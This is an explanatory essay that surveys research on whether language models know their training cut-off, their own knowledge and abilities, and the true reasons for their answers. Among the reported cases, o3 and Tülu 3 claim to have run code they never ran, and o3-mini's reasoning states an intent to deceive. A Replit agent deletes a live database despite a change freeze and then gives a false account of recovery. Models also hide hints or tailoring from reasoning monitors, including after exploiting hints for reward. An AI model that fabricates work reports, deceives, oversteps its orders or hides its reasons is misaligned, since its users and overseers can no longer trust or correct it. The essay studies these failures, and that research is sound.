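Checking a model's statement about its training cut-off requires a date to compare it with. Most developers declare one, but some do not, and the declared date may not match what the model has retained. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures the date by asking the model about the news.

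They sampled about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025 and had a language model turn them into about 8,400 questions. From these they picked 1,713, about seven for each week, whose answers nobody could have known in advance. For example, they could include "On what date did Adan Canto pass away?" but not a question about the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021. Each tested model had to answer briefly or write "I don't know". Another model scored the answers from 0 to 2, and its scores agreed well with those of two human graders.

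If a model's data ends in mid-2024, its scores should drop at about that time. Individual scores are noisy, however, because models forget some old events and guess some new ones. Pęzik and colleagues use a standard method called changepoint detection, which cuts the series of scores into segments so as to minimize a penalized cost. In its simplest form, the cost is

sum of (score − mean of its segment)² + β × number of cuts

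where β is a penalty that stops the method from cutting at every wobble. Suppose eight questions in date order score 2, 2, 1, 2, 0, 0, 1 and 0. Without a cut, the mean is 1 and the squared distances from it add up to 6. With a cut after the fourth question, the means are 1.75 and 0.25, and the squared distances add up to only 1.5. The cut saves 4.5, so it is worth making if β is smaller than that. The method can find several cuts, and it does not need to know the number beforehand.

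| Model | Developer's date | Model's own answer | Measured drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | October or November 2023 | November 2024 and January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023 and December 2024 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | June 2024 | September 2021 or 2023 | June 2024 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | April 2025 | February 2023 and January 2025 |
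| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |

(For Grok-4's own answer, Pęzik and colleagues give November 2023 in their text and October 2023 in their table.)

Their full list has 23 models whose developers state a training cut-off date. Seventeen gave an earlier date than the developer, six gave the same date, and none gave a later one. Four of the six are Llama models, which suggests that Meta supplied the date in training or in the prompt.

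GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, is an extreme case. It gave its cut-off as September 2021, but its scores did not drop on questions about the next two years. On questions about events after September 2023, its average score fell from 0.72 to 0.19, yet it declined only 32 per cent of them, guessing at many of the others. A user who relied on the stated cut-off would distrust answers about 2021 to 2023 that were as good as those about earlier events, and would get no warning about many of the bad answers on later ones.

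Claude Sonnet 4's results are harder to interpret. Its average score was 1.25 up to February 2023, then 0.93 until December 2024, and 0.05 after that. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that Anthropic may have pretrained it on data up to early 2023 and added selected material later. But in their results, the scores of at least a dozen models from eight other companies also drop in February 2023. So many training schedules are unlikely to have coincided, so a shared cause seems more likely, such as harder questions from that month on or a change in the web text that all these companies use.

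The scores also depend on how often a model declines to answer. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 47 per cent of the questions in the middle period and 95 per cent in the last. A model that has learned to refuse questions about recent events would show a drop even if it could answer them correctly.

### Why models answer too early

Many of the cut-off dates that models give are those of other models. OpenAI declared a cut-off of September 2021 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. Both GPT-OSS models and OpenChat 3.5 gave this date, and Gemini 2.0 Flash gave it as one of its two answers. GPT-4o's declared cut-off is October 2023, and models from xAI, Amazon, Mistral and DeepSeek also gave that date. It may be right for some of them, but it is more than a year off for xAI's Grok. Old chatbot transcripts that state a cut-off would spread such dates through both web text and distillation,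 as they do names.

A model could also estimate its cut-off from how much it learned about each period, which would push its answer in the same direction. People keep writing about an event for years. If a developer collects text in January 2025, the web holds much less about November 2024 than it eventually will, so the training data covers the last months before the cut-off only thinly. A model that placed the end of its data where its knowledge becomes sparse would place it too early.

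Pęzik and colleagues offer two guesses about why GPT-OSS gives an early cut-off date. OpenAI may have trained it to give very cautious answers about its knowledge, or its assessment of itself may not match its training data. Caution would explain an early date but not exactly September 2021, which a borrowed answer explains better.

The question "When does your training data end?" may have no single right answer. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) distinguish a model's reported cut-off from its effective cut-off, which can differ from one source to another within the same training data. They collected monthly versions of about 5,000 of the most frequently edited Wikipedia pages, from April 2016 to April 2023, and measured how well a model predicted each version. A model predicts text best when it has seen something very similar in training, so the month whose versions it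 predicts best is its effective cut-off for Wikipedia.

The method worked for three models trained on a collection called the Pile, whose best month was March 2020, the date of the collection's copy of Wikipedia. RedPajama, another open model, had a March 2023 copy of Wikipedia in its training data, but its best month was in mid-2019. Cheng and colleagues searched that data and found that over 80 per cent of the Wikipedia documents were versions from before 2023.

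Much of this old material came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that most developers use. A 2023 Common Crawl release contains versions of Wikipedia articles from as far back as 2016. Developers try to delete duplicates, but their programs miss copies that differ only in spacing or citation numbering. Deleting duplicates can even make a model's knowledge older. The Pile, a training dataset, included its Wikipedia copy three times by design. When developers trained a model on a version without the repeats, outdated copies from the web made up a larger share of the Wikipedia text, and the model's effective cut-off moved back.

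A declared cut-off is therefore at best the date of the newest training data. Cheng and colleagues give the example of someone who asks for tax advice from a model whose declared cut-off is in 2023 but whose knowledge of the tax code effectively stops in 2022. The model would mislead this user even if it correctly stated the date its developer declared.

### Denying knowledge and claiming it

A cut-off date only summarises what a model knows, but a model can also be asked whether it knows a particular fact. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this with 2,226 dated facts about the United States from 1999 to 2026, covering economic statistics, month-end share prices and decisions by the Federal Reserve, the central bank. They were interested because investors test a model's forecasting on past data. The test is worthless if the model already knows what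 happened, so some investors ask the model whether it does.

For each fact, the model first chose the right value from a short list. In a separate question, each value appeared twice on the list, once labelled "I know this value" and once labelled "I do not know this value" and presented as a best guess. The model's choice therefore gave both an answer and a claim about whether it knew that answer.

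Economic figures often barely change from month to month, so a model could score well by repeating the previous month's figure. Qian and colleagues therefore measured knowledge only on numerical facts for which this fails, and they weighted the Federal Reserve's decisions so that always answering "unchanged" would not help. This left 1,340 facts, on which guessing would be right about 27 per cent of the time.

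| Model | Right answers | Claims to know | Right when it claims to know | Right when it denies knowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 95% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 65% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 83% | 34% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 43% | 48% | 58% | 29% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37% | 69% | 40% | 30% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36% | 71% | 38% | 31% |

The gap between what GPT-5 claimed to know and what it got right was widest for share prices. It claimed to know only 5 per cent of them but got 59 per cent right. For example, it said that it did not know Intel's closing price for January 2021 and then guessed $55.51, which was correct. It did the same for Chevron's price in January 2006.

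Some of these denials are reasonable. A person who would recognize the right price in a list of four might still say that he doesn't know it, and being right 61 per cent of the time is well short of certainty. GPT-5's claims to know are also informative, since it was right far more often when it made them. (The comparison of 76 with 38 per cent is a little loose, because the claims cover all 2,226 facts.) But an investor can't rely on a denial to show that GPT-5 lacks the knowledge. For events within the period that GPT-5 knows about, it was right on 75 per cent of the facts it said it didn't know, against 33 per cent for later events.

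The small Qwen models have the opposite fault. They claimed knowledge of roughly 70 per cent of the facts but did only slightly better than chance. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell to about the level of guessing after the second quarter of 2021, but the model went on claiming to know the facts until the first quarter of 2023. On the news questions in LLMLagBench, the same model's last drop in performance came at September 2023, so its knowledge of news events apparently extends much later than its knowledge of monthly statistics. Cheng and colleagues found the same unevenness between sources.

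Qian and colleagues also told the models to answer as if it were the month before the event. GPT-5 then claimed prior knowledge in 1 per cent of cases, down from 39 per cent, but its accuracy only fell from 76 to 75 per cent, so it still had the knowledge. GPT-5 may have been playing along, as instructed. Even so, a model's claims about what it knows are not a reliable guide to what it has stored if one line in the prompt can change them this much.

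### Size, context and abilities

Before these specialized tests, *Me, Myself, and AI* (Laine et al., 2024) introduced a much broader one, the Situational Awareness Dataset. It has more than 13,000 questions in seven categories, which test, among other things, whether a model can recognize its own writing, predict its own behaviour and tell a test from real use. All 16 models in the study did better than chance, but even the best, Claude 3 Opus, was far below the human baseline on some tasks. The overall score combines very different abilities, so a model could raise it without learning anything about how it was built.

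Outsiders often cannot check what a model says about its design because the developer keeps the facts secret. The usual measure of a model's size is its parameter count, the number of weights in the network. In their list of models, Pęzik and colleagues could give no parameter count for any Claude, Gemini or Grok model, or for GPT-4o. If one of these models states a figure, outsiders have little reason to believe it, but they cannot check it.

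The names of open models often include their size, as in Llama-3.3-70B, which has 70 billion parameters, so a model that knew its full name could read its size from it. But the four models in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* that nearly always gave the right family never gave their exact model name, which is needed to determine the size. The name can also be misleading. Pęzik and colleagues list Mixtral-8x22B at 22 billion parameters, but its developer, Mistral, gives a total of 141 billion.

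The maximum context length and the way a model splits text into fragments (its tokenization) also vary between companies and versions. A model that has read about GPT-4's context limit or tokenization could repeat those facts as if they described itself, as models do with GPT-3.5's cut-off date. Outsiders can often check these claims, because developers usually publish the context limit and many services report how many fragments they counted in a text.

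Some facts about a model can still change after post-training ends. *Forty Questions* points out that a company hosting a model may quantize its weights, which means storing them with less precision, or change how much the model reasons before answering. A model that had learned the precision of its weights in training would then be wrong about a quantized copy.

A model can falsely claim an ability, or act as if it had one that it lacks. Li and colleagues count false claims of ability as a type of identity confusion, and give the example of a general chatbot that says it can diagnose illnesses. Tülu 3 acts as if it could run programs, which it cannot. About 7 per cent of the data for its first stage of post-training came from a set of mathematics problems in which 65 per cent of the answers use sympy, a Python tool for algebra. Tülu 3 learned to write such code in its answers and then make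 up the results.

Murray and colleagues found that a question's formatting could trigger this. In the same training set, 23 per cent of the problems contained LaTeX, a notation for typesetting mathematics, compared with 0.07 per cent in the other mathematics sets. When they added LaTeX to ordinary problems without changing their meaning, Tülu 3 used sympy 50 per cent more often, and its accuracy fell because the invented results were often wrong. A later stage of training, which rewarded only correct answers to mathematics problems, did not remove the behaviour.

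## When a model says what it did and why, is the account true?

### Work that never happened

When Tülu 3 makes up a program's output, it falsely reports having run the program. Whoever wrote its training answers had presumably run the code, but Tülu 3 could only imitate the text. Murray and colleagues found that a system prompt can suppress some of the habits they traced to training data, so telling the model there that it has no tools might help.

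More capable models have made similar claims in conversation. In April 2025 the research organization Transluce published its tests of a pre-release version of o3, an OpenAI model that writes a long chain of thought before it answers. In these tests o3 had no way to run code, but it often claimed to have run some. In one conversation it said it had used a 2021 MacBook Pro outside ChatGPT and copied the numbers into its answer. In another, it gave a number that it wrongly said was prime, then blamed a copying error when the user objected.

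Transluce suggested several causes but did not establish which was right. Guessing and a tendency to agree with users could affect any chatbot, while other causes apply mainly to reasoning models. OpenAI trained o3's series of models with large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought. If such training rewards only correct final answers, a model gets no reward for admitting that it cannot do a task. o3 may also have practised with a code tool that it lacked in the tests. If so, "I ran this" had often been true during training.

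Missing reasoning is another suggested cause. OpenAI's software removed o3's earlier chain of thought from the context before each new turn. When a user asked how o3 had arrived at a number, the context still contained the number but not the reasoning behind it. The truthful answer was that o3 could no longer tell. But people seldom say that about something they did a minute ago, so the training text offers few examples to imitate. Missing reasoning explains o3's excuses better than its original claims, which it often made while the reasoning was still in the context.

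Some false claims of finished work look deliberate. Halstead and Westover asked o3-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, for the result of a piece of code and told it to carry out the algorithm exactly as written. They report that difficult requests like this often lead a reasoning model to express an intention to deceive in its chain of thought. If a model writes there that it cannot follow the steps, then tells the user it has followed them, it is not confabulating. If a model shows no reasoning, the user can't tell from its answer alone whether it was being deceptive or making an honest mistake.

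Deception does not explain every false account. The model o3 told one user that it had spent a weekend reading documents, when the reading had taken 36 seconds. Nobody would believe this claim, and the model had nothing to gain from it, but a person given the same task might have made it truthfully.

Instructions can also stop a model from telling the truth. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) investigated why a model had invented a file name in a tool call. The system prompt told the model to reply in a set format with "NO other text". When they removed that rule, the model pointed out that the file was missing.

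### Asking a chatbot about its mistakes

Users often ask a chatbot why it did something wrong. *ChatGPT will apologize for anything*, a post on the blog AI Weirdness, notes that even journalists treat the replies as informative. The blogger asked ChatGPT about a conversation that never happened, in which it had supposedly urged her company to hire a giraffe as chief executive, and ChatGPT apologized. Since a model can apologize for advice it never gave, an apology is not evidence that it has looked back at what it did.

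A model's confession can mix true and false statements. Nolan (2025) reported in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database* that an agent (a model that carries out tasks by running commands) from the company Replit deleted a live database belonging to the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, who had ordered a freeze on changes. When he questioned the agent, it admitted running unauthorized commands and said it had panicked when its queries came back empty. It also told him that he could not restore the data, but he then restored it by hand.

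The agent's commands would normally have been in its context, so it could have compared them with its instructions. Its statement about restoring the data was probably a guess based on what it had learned about databases in general. Its claim that it panicked is harder to assess. Something in its activations might have played a part comparable to panic, but an engineer who had deleted a database would also say that he had panicked, and the incident doesn't show whether the agent was doing more than repeating what such an engineer would say.

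Some questions concern events that happened entirely outside the model. In August 2025 the social network X briefly suspended Grok for what it called "inappropriate posts". Gizmodo (2025) reported that Grok then gave three conflicting accounts of the suspension. X made that decision, so even perfect access to Grok's own activations would not have revealed the reason.

### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

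Researchers can usually find out easily whether a model ran a program. Finding out why it gave an answer is much harder, so they often introduce a cause themselves and see whether the model mentions it. Turpin and colleagues introduced this test in 2023. They gave models questions along with a hint that pointed to a particular answer. In some prompts, for example, the right choice in every worked example was (A), and in others the user suggested an answer. If a model switches to the hinted answer when the hint is added, the hint probably caused the change.

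According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), hints towards wrong answers lowered models' accuracy by as much as 36 per cent on a set of tasks. The models wrote detailed arguments for the wrong answers and almost never mentioned the hints. Researchers call such explanations unfaithful because they omit what caused the answer.

Turpin and colleagues tested models that had not been specially trained to reason at length. In April 2025, researchers at Anthropic repeated the test with two models that had. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25 per cent of the cases in which it had used it, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. The unfaithful chains of thought were longer than the faithful ones, so the hint was not left out for brevity.

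Young then tested 12 open-weight models. Each answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with each of six hints. One hint was that a Stanford professor believed a certain answer, another that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation, and a third that it came from unauthorized access to the answer key. The hinted answer was always wrong. Models switched to it in 10,276 cases, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the chain of thought openly relied on the hint in 69.7 per cent of them.

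| Model | Reasoning openly relies on the hint | Reasoning mentions the hint | Final answer mentions the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 73.1% | 93.8% | 9.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 99.3% | 79.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 59.5% | 29.8% |

The first column of results comes from the judge. The other two come from a simple search for words such as "professor", which matches passing mentions as well as admissions. Qwen3.5-27B almost always mentioned the hint, but in nearly a third of cases the judge did not find that its reasoning relied on the hint.

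Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1, 75 per cent, is almost twice Anthropic's 39 per cent. He gives three likely reasons: his hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and his judge accepted more as an acknowledgment. A second method of judging the same cases, which began with a keyword search, put the overall rate at 82.6 per cent instead of 69.7. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) explains that researchers can't observe a model's decision-making directly and have to rely on proxies, which can give different results. The higher figure for DeepSeek-R1 therefore isn't good evidence of progress.

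The test may also slightly understate how faithful the models' accounts are. A model whose answers vary could switch to the hinted one by chance, and its reasoning would then be accurate without mentioning the hint. But chance would not easily explain why the rate of acknowledgement depended so much on the kind of hint. Models acknowledged the hint about unauthorized access in 79.4 per cent of cases, the professor's opinion in 53.9 per cent and their own supposed earlier answer in only 35.5 per cent. The number of parameters a model used at a time explained very little of the variation between models.

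Young also cites Cornish and Rogers's study of 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. This may be because models follow human writing habits. People would be expected to mention a stolen answer key, but they often present a solution as their own after getting useful help.

Most users see only the final answer, which mentions the hint far less often. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young examined 10,506 cases in which a model had chosen the hinted answer over the correct one. The hint appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4 per cent of them and nowhere in 11.8 per cent. He interprets the difference between the reasoning and the answer as suppression, but the prompts in *Lie to Me* told the models to select exactly one answer, so the answers might have left out the hint only because they were short.

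Outside such tests, a preference mentioned somewhere in a user's emails may sway a model. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*. They gave 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.6, questions on which people disagree, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. Each prompt also contained evidence of the user's leanings, either as a summary or as raw material such as emails, in either the user's message or a tool call's result.

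Gema and colleagues took answers that matched the user's preference and checked whether the chain of thought stated a decision to tailor them. All 15 models stated this decision less often when the evidence of the preference came from a tool result than when the same wording appeared in the user's message. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 points. The models also stated the decision less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material.

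Some of the matching answers may have been coincidences. Gema and colleagues excluded cases in which the model took a firm position without the evidence, but the model had only two sides to choose from, and overall its answers matched the preference 43 to 58 per cent of the time. If evidence from tools influenced the models less, a larger share of the matches would be coincidental, which would explain part of the gap but is unlikely to explain a gap of 77 points.

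### Adding 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic had Claude 3.5 Haiku add 36 and 59 and traced the activations that led to its answer, 95. They found two parallel paths. One estimated the sum at roughly 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to get the sum's last digit, 5. If the estimate is off by no more than five, 95 is the only number that fits both results.

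When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. This method is correct, and part of it resembles the path for the last digits. But the researchers found no step in which the network carried a 1, and the school method doesn't include a rough estimate of the whole sum.

Their tracing method uses a simplified copy of the network, so it can miss things. They checked some of the results by altering activations in the original model and watching how its output changed, so the two paths are unlikely to be an artefact of the copy. The model also gave its explanation in a separate reply after it had finished the sum, which makes it an after-the-fact account, unlike a chain of thought.

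A written chain of thought can differ from the computation that produces the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* describes mathematics problems in which a model makes a mistake in one step but reaches the right answer without mentioning a correction. Following the written steps would give a different answer, so the model must have done some of the work outside the text, for example by recalling the answer from training.

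### The smallest change that would flip a decision

A person who understands his own decision should be able to say what would have changed it. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne) tests whether seven models can do this. Suppose a model judges a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135 to be at high risk of heart disease, and a doctor asks what blood pressure would have made it say "low risk". If the model's judgment changes at 110, the best answer is 110. An answer of 125 would be false, while 80 would be true but would tell the doctor much less about how the model decides.

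Mayne's team used three small datasets that described each case by a few features, such as age and blood pressure. They first had the model judge every case, which showed exactly where its decisions changed. Then they asked it for a change that would flip a given decision and tested the suggestion in a fresh conversation, where the model could not see its earlier answers.

With no further instructions, the models almost always suggested changes that flipped the decision, but the changes were often much larger than necessary. When Mayne's team asked for the smallest change that would work, the models usually suggested one that was too small to flip the decision. A doctor acting on such an answer might prescribe a drug to lower the patient's blood pressure slightly, and the model would still rate the risk as high.

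In their chains of thought, the models did not try to work out how they would judge the altered case. Telling them to consider several candidates and predict their own decision on each made almost no difference. The most advanced models did only slightly better than weaker ones, so the problem does not seem to be a lack of general ability.

### Why models explain themselves as people do

Pretraining text contains many sums with their answers and many explanations of how to add. A network can learn to predict the answers using any method of addition that works, but to predict the explanations it has to learn what people write about adding. The Anthropic researchers concluded that Claude 3.5 Haiku had acquired these as two separate skills, and that learning to explain addition had given it no insight into its own method.

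Post-training does not normally connect a model's explanation to the computation behind its answer either. The human rater or grading program has the question, the answer and the explanation, but not the activations. Suppose two models choose the same answer to a chemistry question and give the same chemical argument for it, but the first chose it because of that argument and the second because the prompt said a professor favoured it. Any score based on the text will be the same for both, so training cannot favour the honest one. Training might even discourage honesty, if raters prefer a chemical argument to the admission "I went along with the professor".

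Rewarding correct answers does not solve the problem. Young reports that in the Anthropic study, this kind of reinforcement learning made reasoning somewhat more faithful, but the improvement soon levelled off. When the training led a model to exploit hints for reward, the model mentioned them less than 2 per cent of the time. The reward depended only on the answer, not on whether the reasoning revealed where the answer came from.

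Training on human text also teaches a model the usual form of an explanation, and the model may use that form where it does not fit. Murray and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 "Is 5+8=13?" The equation is right, but the model replied in the form of a correction, saying that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13.

The argument is weaker for reasoning that comes before the answer. A network can do only a limited amount of computation for each word, but it can read back what it has written, so on a hard problem the chain of thought may help produce the answer. Young describes experiments by Lanham and colleagues, who cut Claude models' chains of thought short or inserted mistakes, then checked whether the answer changed. The effect varied widely between tasks. Where the answer did change, the text was part of the cause, though something the text left out could also have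 influenced the answer.

Mayne also makes an exception to his general claim that training gives models no reason to learn about themselves. A model that works on a problem for hours may plan better if it can judge what it is good at, so training on long tasks could encourage some self-knowledge. Knowing its abilities would not necessarily include knowing the reasons for particular answers. Researchers have also begun to train models directly on whether their explanations are true.

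### Stockings and photographs

People also give false reasons for what they do. In a study reported in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When asked for their reasons, none mentioned the position, and nearly all denied that it could have influenced them.

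Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour using general beliefs about what makes a person act in a certain way. In several of their studies, outsiders who had only heard about the situation gave much the same reasons as the participants. Such an explanation is right only if the general belief happens to fit the case. Something very similar seems to happen when a language model says it added two numbers by carrying the 1.

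In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. Sometimes the researchers used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked them why they had chosen it. Participants did not notice about three-quarters of these swaps. Many gave reasons for a choice they had not made, and some pointed to a feature that only the rejected face had, such as earrings. Johansson and Hall call this choice blindness.

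A similar trick works on a language model, but for a different reason. If someone changes the model's earlier answer in the transcript and sends it back, the model usually processes the altered text from the beginning and computes new activations from it, so no trace of the original choice remains. The participant's brain, by contrast, made the original choice and could have kept a memory of it. Missing the swap is therefore a lapse for a person, but a model may have nothing to compare the altered answer with.

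Borrowed explanations are also more likely to be wrong when a model gives them. The shoppers were wrong about the stockings, but their beliefs about why people buy things came from observing people and were often good enough. A language model applies explanations of human thinking to a system that works differently. For example, the school method of addition describes what many people do on paper, but it doesn't describe how Claude 3.5 Haiku added.

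Models are easier to test than people in one respect, because a researcher can change one word of the prompt and repeat the test as often as necessary. Nisbett and Wilson could not send a shopper back to choose again with no memory of the first choice.

Karvonen and colleagues did this to find out why Google's Gemma-3-27B had misread a piece of code. The code defined a function called randomNum, with inputs named max and min. In 26 of 30 attempts, Gemma gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, when the correct range was 2 to 11. When they renamed the inputs a and b and left the arithmetic unchanged, it made the mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts, which showed that the original names had caused it.

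### Can an unfaithful explanation still be useful?

No explanation lists every cause. If a bank clerk says he refused a loan because the applicant's income was too low, he leaves out most of what went on in his brain, but his explanation still helps us predict what he would do with an applicant who had a higher income. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) judge language models' explanations by whether they help us make this kind of prediction. Mayne also helped find that models cannot say where their decisions change.

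They asked 18 models for yes-or-no judgments on matters such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee was about to resign, and for an explanation of each. Five other models then had to predict how the first would judge a similar case that differed in at most two features. They did this once with the explanation and once without it. The measure of an explanation's value is the share of the possible improvement that it delivers:

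gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictors are right 75 per cent of the time without the explanation and 82 per cent with it, they have gained 7 of a possible 25 points, or 28 per cent. The actual gains ranged from 11 to 37 per cent, depending on the model, and accuracy rose by 4 to 11 points. Using the chain of thought instead of the explanation written for the user led to the same conclusion.

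A gain of 100 per cent was impossible because models do not always give the same judgment on the same case. Mayne and colleagues calculated that even someone who knew the most likely answer to every question could have achieved a gain of only 78 per cent for Qwen3-32B and 91 per cent for Gemma-3-27B. Each model's explanations gave a gain of about 35 per cent, so most of the shortfall was not due to randomness.

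Explanations could help simply because they are sensible, whoever writes them. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The gain fell by only 2 to 4 percentage points, such as from 30 to 28 per cent for the Claude models. The difference may reflect self-knowledge, but most of the benefit came from information that an outsider could have supplied, as in the studies by Nisbett and Wilson.

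Between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue straight, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would follow the principle of not actively intervening. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve and kill the men. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similarly misleading explanation for the same dilemma. Each model answered each version only once, so chance might have played a part, but it is less likely to have produced the same pattern in both models.

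Mayne and colleagues found little sign in general that models learn to hide sexism or racism. When the models predicted people's incomes, their explanations were more likely to mislead if the two cases differed in education or occupation, but not if they differed in sex, race or age. The models seem to have been worse at describing how they used the relevant facts than at disclosing their use of sensitive ones. Explanations were least helpful for moral dilemmas, with an average gain of 6 per cent, and most helpful for diabetes, with 43 per cent.

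These results are compatible with the finding that models fail to identify the smallest change that would flip a decision. "His blood pressure is high" helps an observer predict that the model will rate a patient with much lower blood pressure as lower risk, but it doesn't give the exact value at which the model's decision would change. An explanation can therefore name the right factors and still not help an observer predict the decision in a case near that value.

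The experiments also made explaining easier than usual, because every question listed a few features and almost any sensible explanation would mention some of the ones that mattered. In ordinary use, the cause may be something nobody would think to list. Karvonen and colleagues found that one model had turned a light-hearted comedy into a story of psychological decline because the prompt contained the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". With "I love being accepted" instead, the story stayed a comedy. In reasoning models, they found many behaviours whose cause was hard to predict even from the full chain of thought.

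How useful an incomplete explanation is also depends on what one wants to learn from it. If a model writes that it is going to cheat on a test, a supervisor learns something important, even if the rest of the reasoning is unfaithful. But the supervisor can't conclude that the model didn't cheat just because its reasoning doesn't mention cheating. Gema and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, look for answers tailored to a user's preferences, with and without access to the chain of thought. Access helped when the preference appeared in the user's message, but made no detectable difference when it came from a tool.

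## Does a model know its own behaviour better than an outsider does?

A model's explanation of itself can be useful without showing self-knowledge, since Mayne and colleagues' observers learned almost as much from another model's explanations. Philosophers use the term "privileged access" for a way of learning about one's own states that other people do not have. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of a hungry man, who can tell that he is hungry without watching what he does, while everyone else has to watch him or ask.

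To test a model for privileged access, researchers compare it with an outsider, usually a second model, that has the same evidence. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua et al., 2024) gives the example of a model that correctly says it is bad at multiplying three-digit numbers. If its training included many corrections of such sums, a second model that saw the corrections could reach the same conclusion. The comparison suggests privileged access only if the first model does better than the second. The result depends heavily on how much evidence the outsider gets and how closely it resembles the first model, and researchers disagree about both.

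### Predicting one's own answers

Binder and colleagues asked models how they would respond to a given prompt. For example, a question might give the unfinished sentence "Near the summits of Mount" and ask for the second letter of the model's continuation. If the model would have continued with "Fuji", the right reply is "u". Other questions asked whether the model would answer with an even number, or choose the option that brought more wealth. The model could not use a chain of thought, so it had to work out the letter without first writing "Fuji". The researchers also gave it the prompt alone in a separate conversation, to check its prediction against its actual response.

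Without special training, models scored about as well as they would have by always giving the most common answer. Binder and colleagues therefore fine-tuned each model on 30,000 of these questions with the correct answers, then tested it on sets of prompts left out of the fine-tuning. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6 to 49.4 per cent.

The examples alone might have produced this gain, so they also trained other models on the same number and mix of examples of the first model's behaviour. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own answers correctly 48.5 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted Llama's answers only 31.8 per cent of the time. GPT-4o scored 49.4 per cent on itself, and Llama scored 36.6 per cent on GPT-4o. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so a difference in general ability can't explain the result. More examples didn't close the gap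 either, as GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35 per cent after 10,000 examples in a separate analysis. The oldest model, GPT-3.5, had an advantage of only 0.8 percentage points when it predicted itself.

Models trained on their own behaviour also became better at predicting how often their answers would have a given property, although the training examples gave only the most likely answer. For example, if a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60 per cent of the time, "bear" 30 per cent and "bat" 10 per cent, the second letter of its answer is "a" 70 per cent of the time. On a test of such predictions, training a model on its own behaviour reduced its average error from 23.0 to 8.7. An outsider trained on the same behaviour had an error of 21.3.

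Binder and colleagues then took the GPT-4o model that had learned to predict its own answers and changed its behaviour by training it further on 1,000 answers written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This training also changed how it responded to other prompts, but included no hypothetical questions. Afterwards, the model's predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and its old behaviour 21.7 per cent. A model that had memorized a description of itself would have kept predicting its old behaviour. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports a similar pattern in five open models that had learned to explain their answers, with explanations that fitted each model's current behaviour better than its behaviour before the training.

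Binder and colleagues suggest that the network simulates itself. Some layers would work out the continuation "Fuji", and later layers would pick out its second letter. This would explain why the trained models failed when the answer was long, since a network can hardly compose a whole film review within the computation for a single word. The models could not predict the sentiment of a review they would write, the name of the main character in a story, or the length of their own response.

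They also failed on some questions of more practical interest. Llama predicted whether hints or follow-up questions such as "Are you sure?" would change its answer with 74.5 per cent accuracy, but GPT-4o predicted this about Llama with 76.5 per cent accuracy. The training also did not consistently improve scores on the Situational Awareness Dataset, except on a task much like the training questions. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that self-prediction had no practical use where it did work, because anyone can find out what a model would say to a short prompt by giving it the prompt.

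### When the outsider is a near twin

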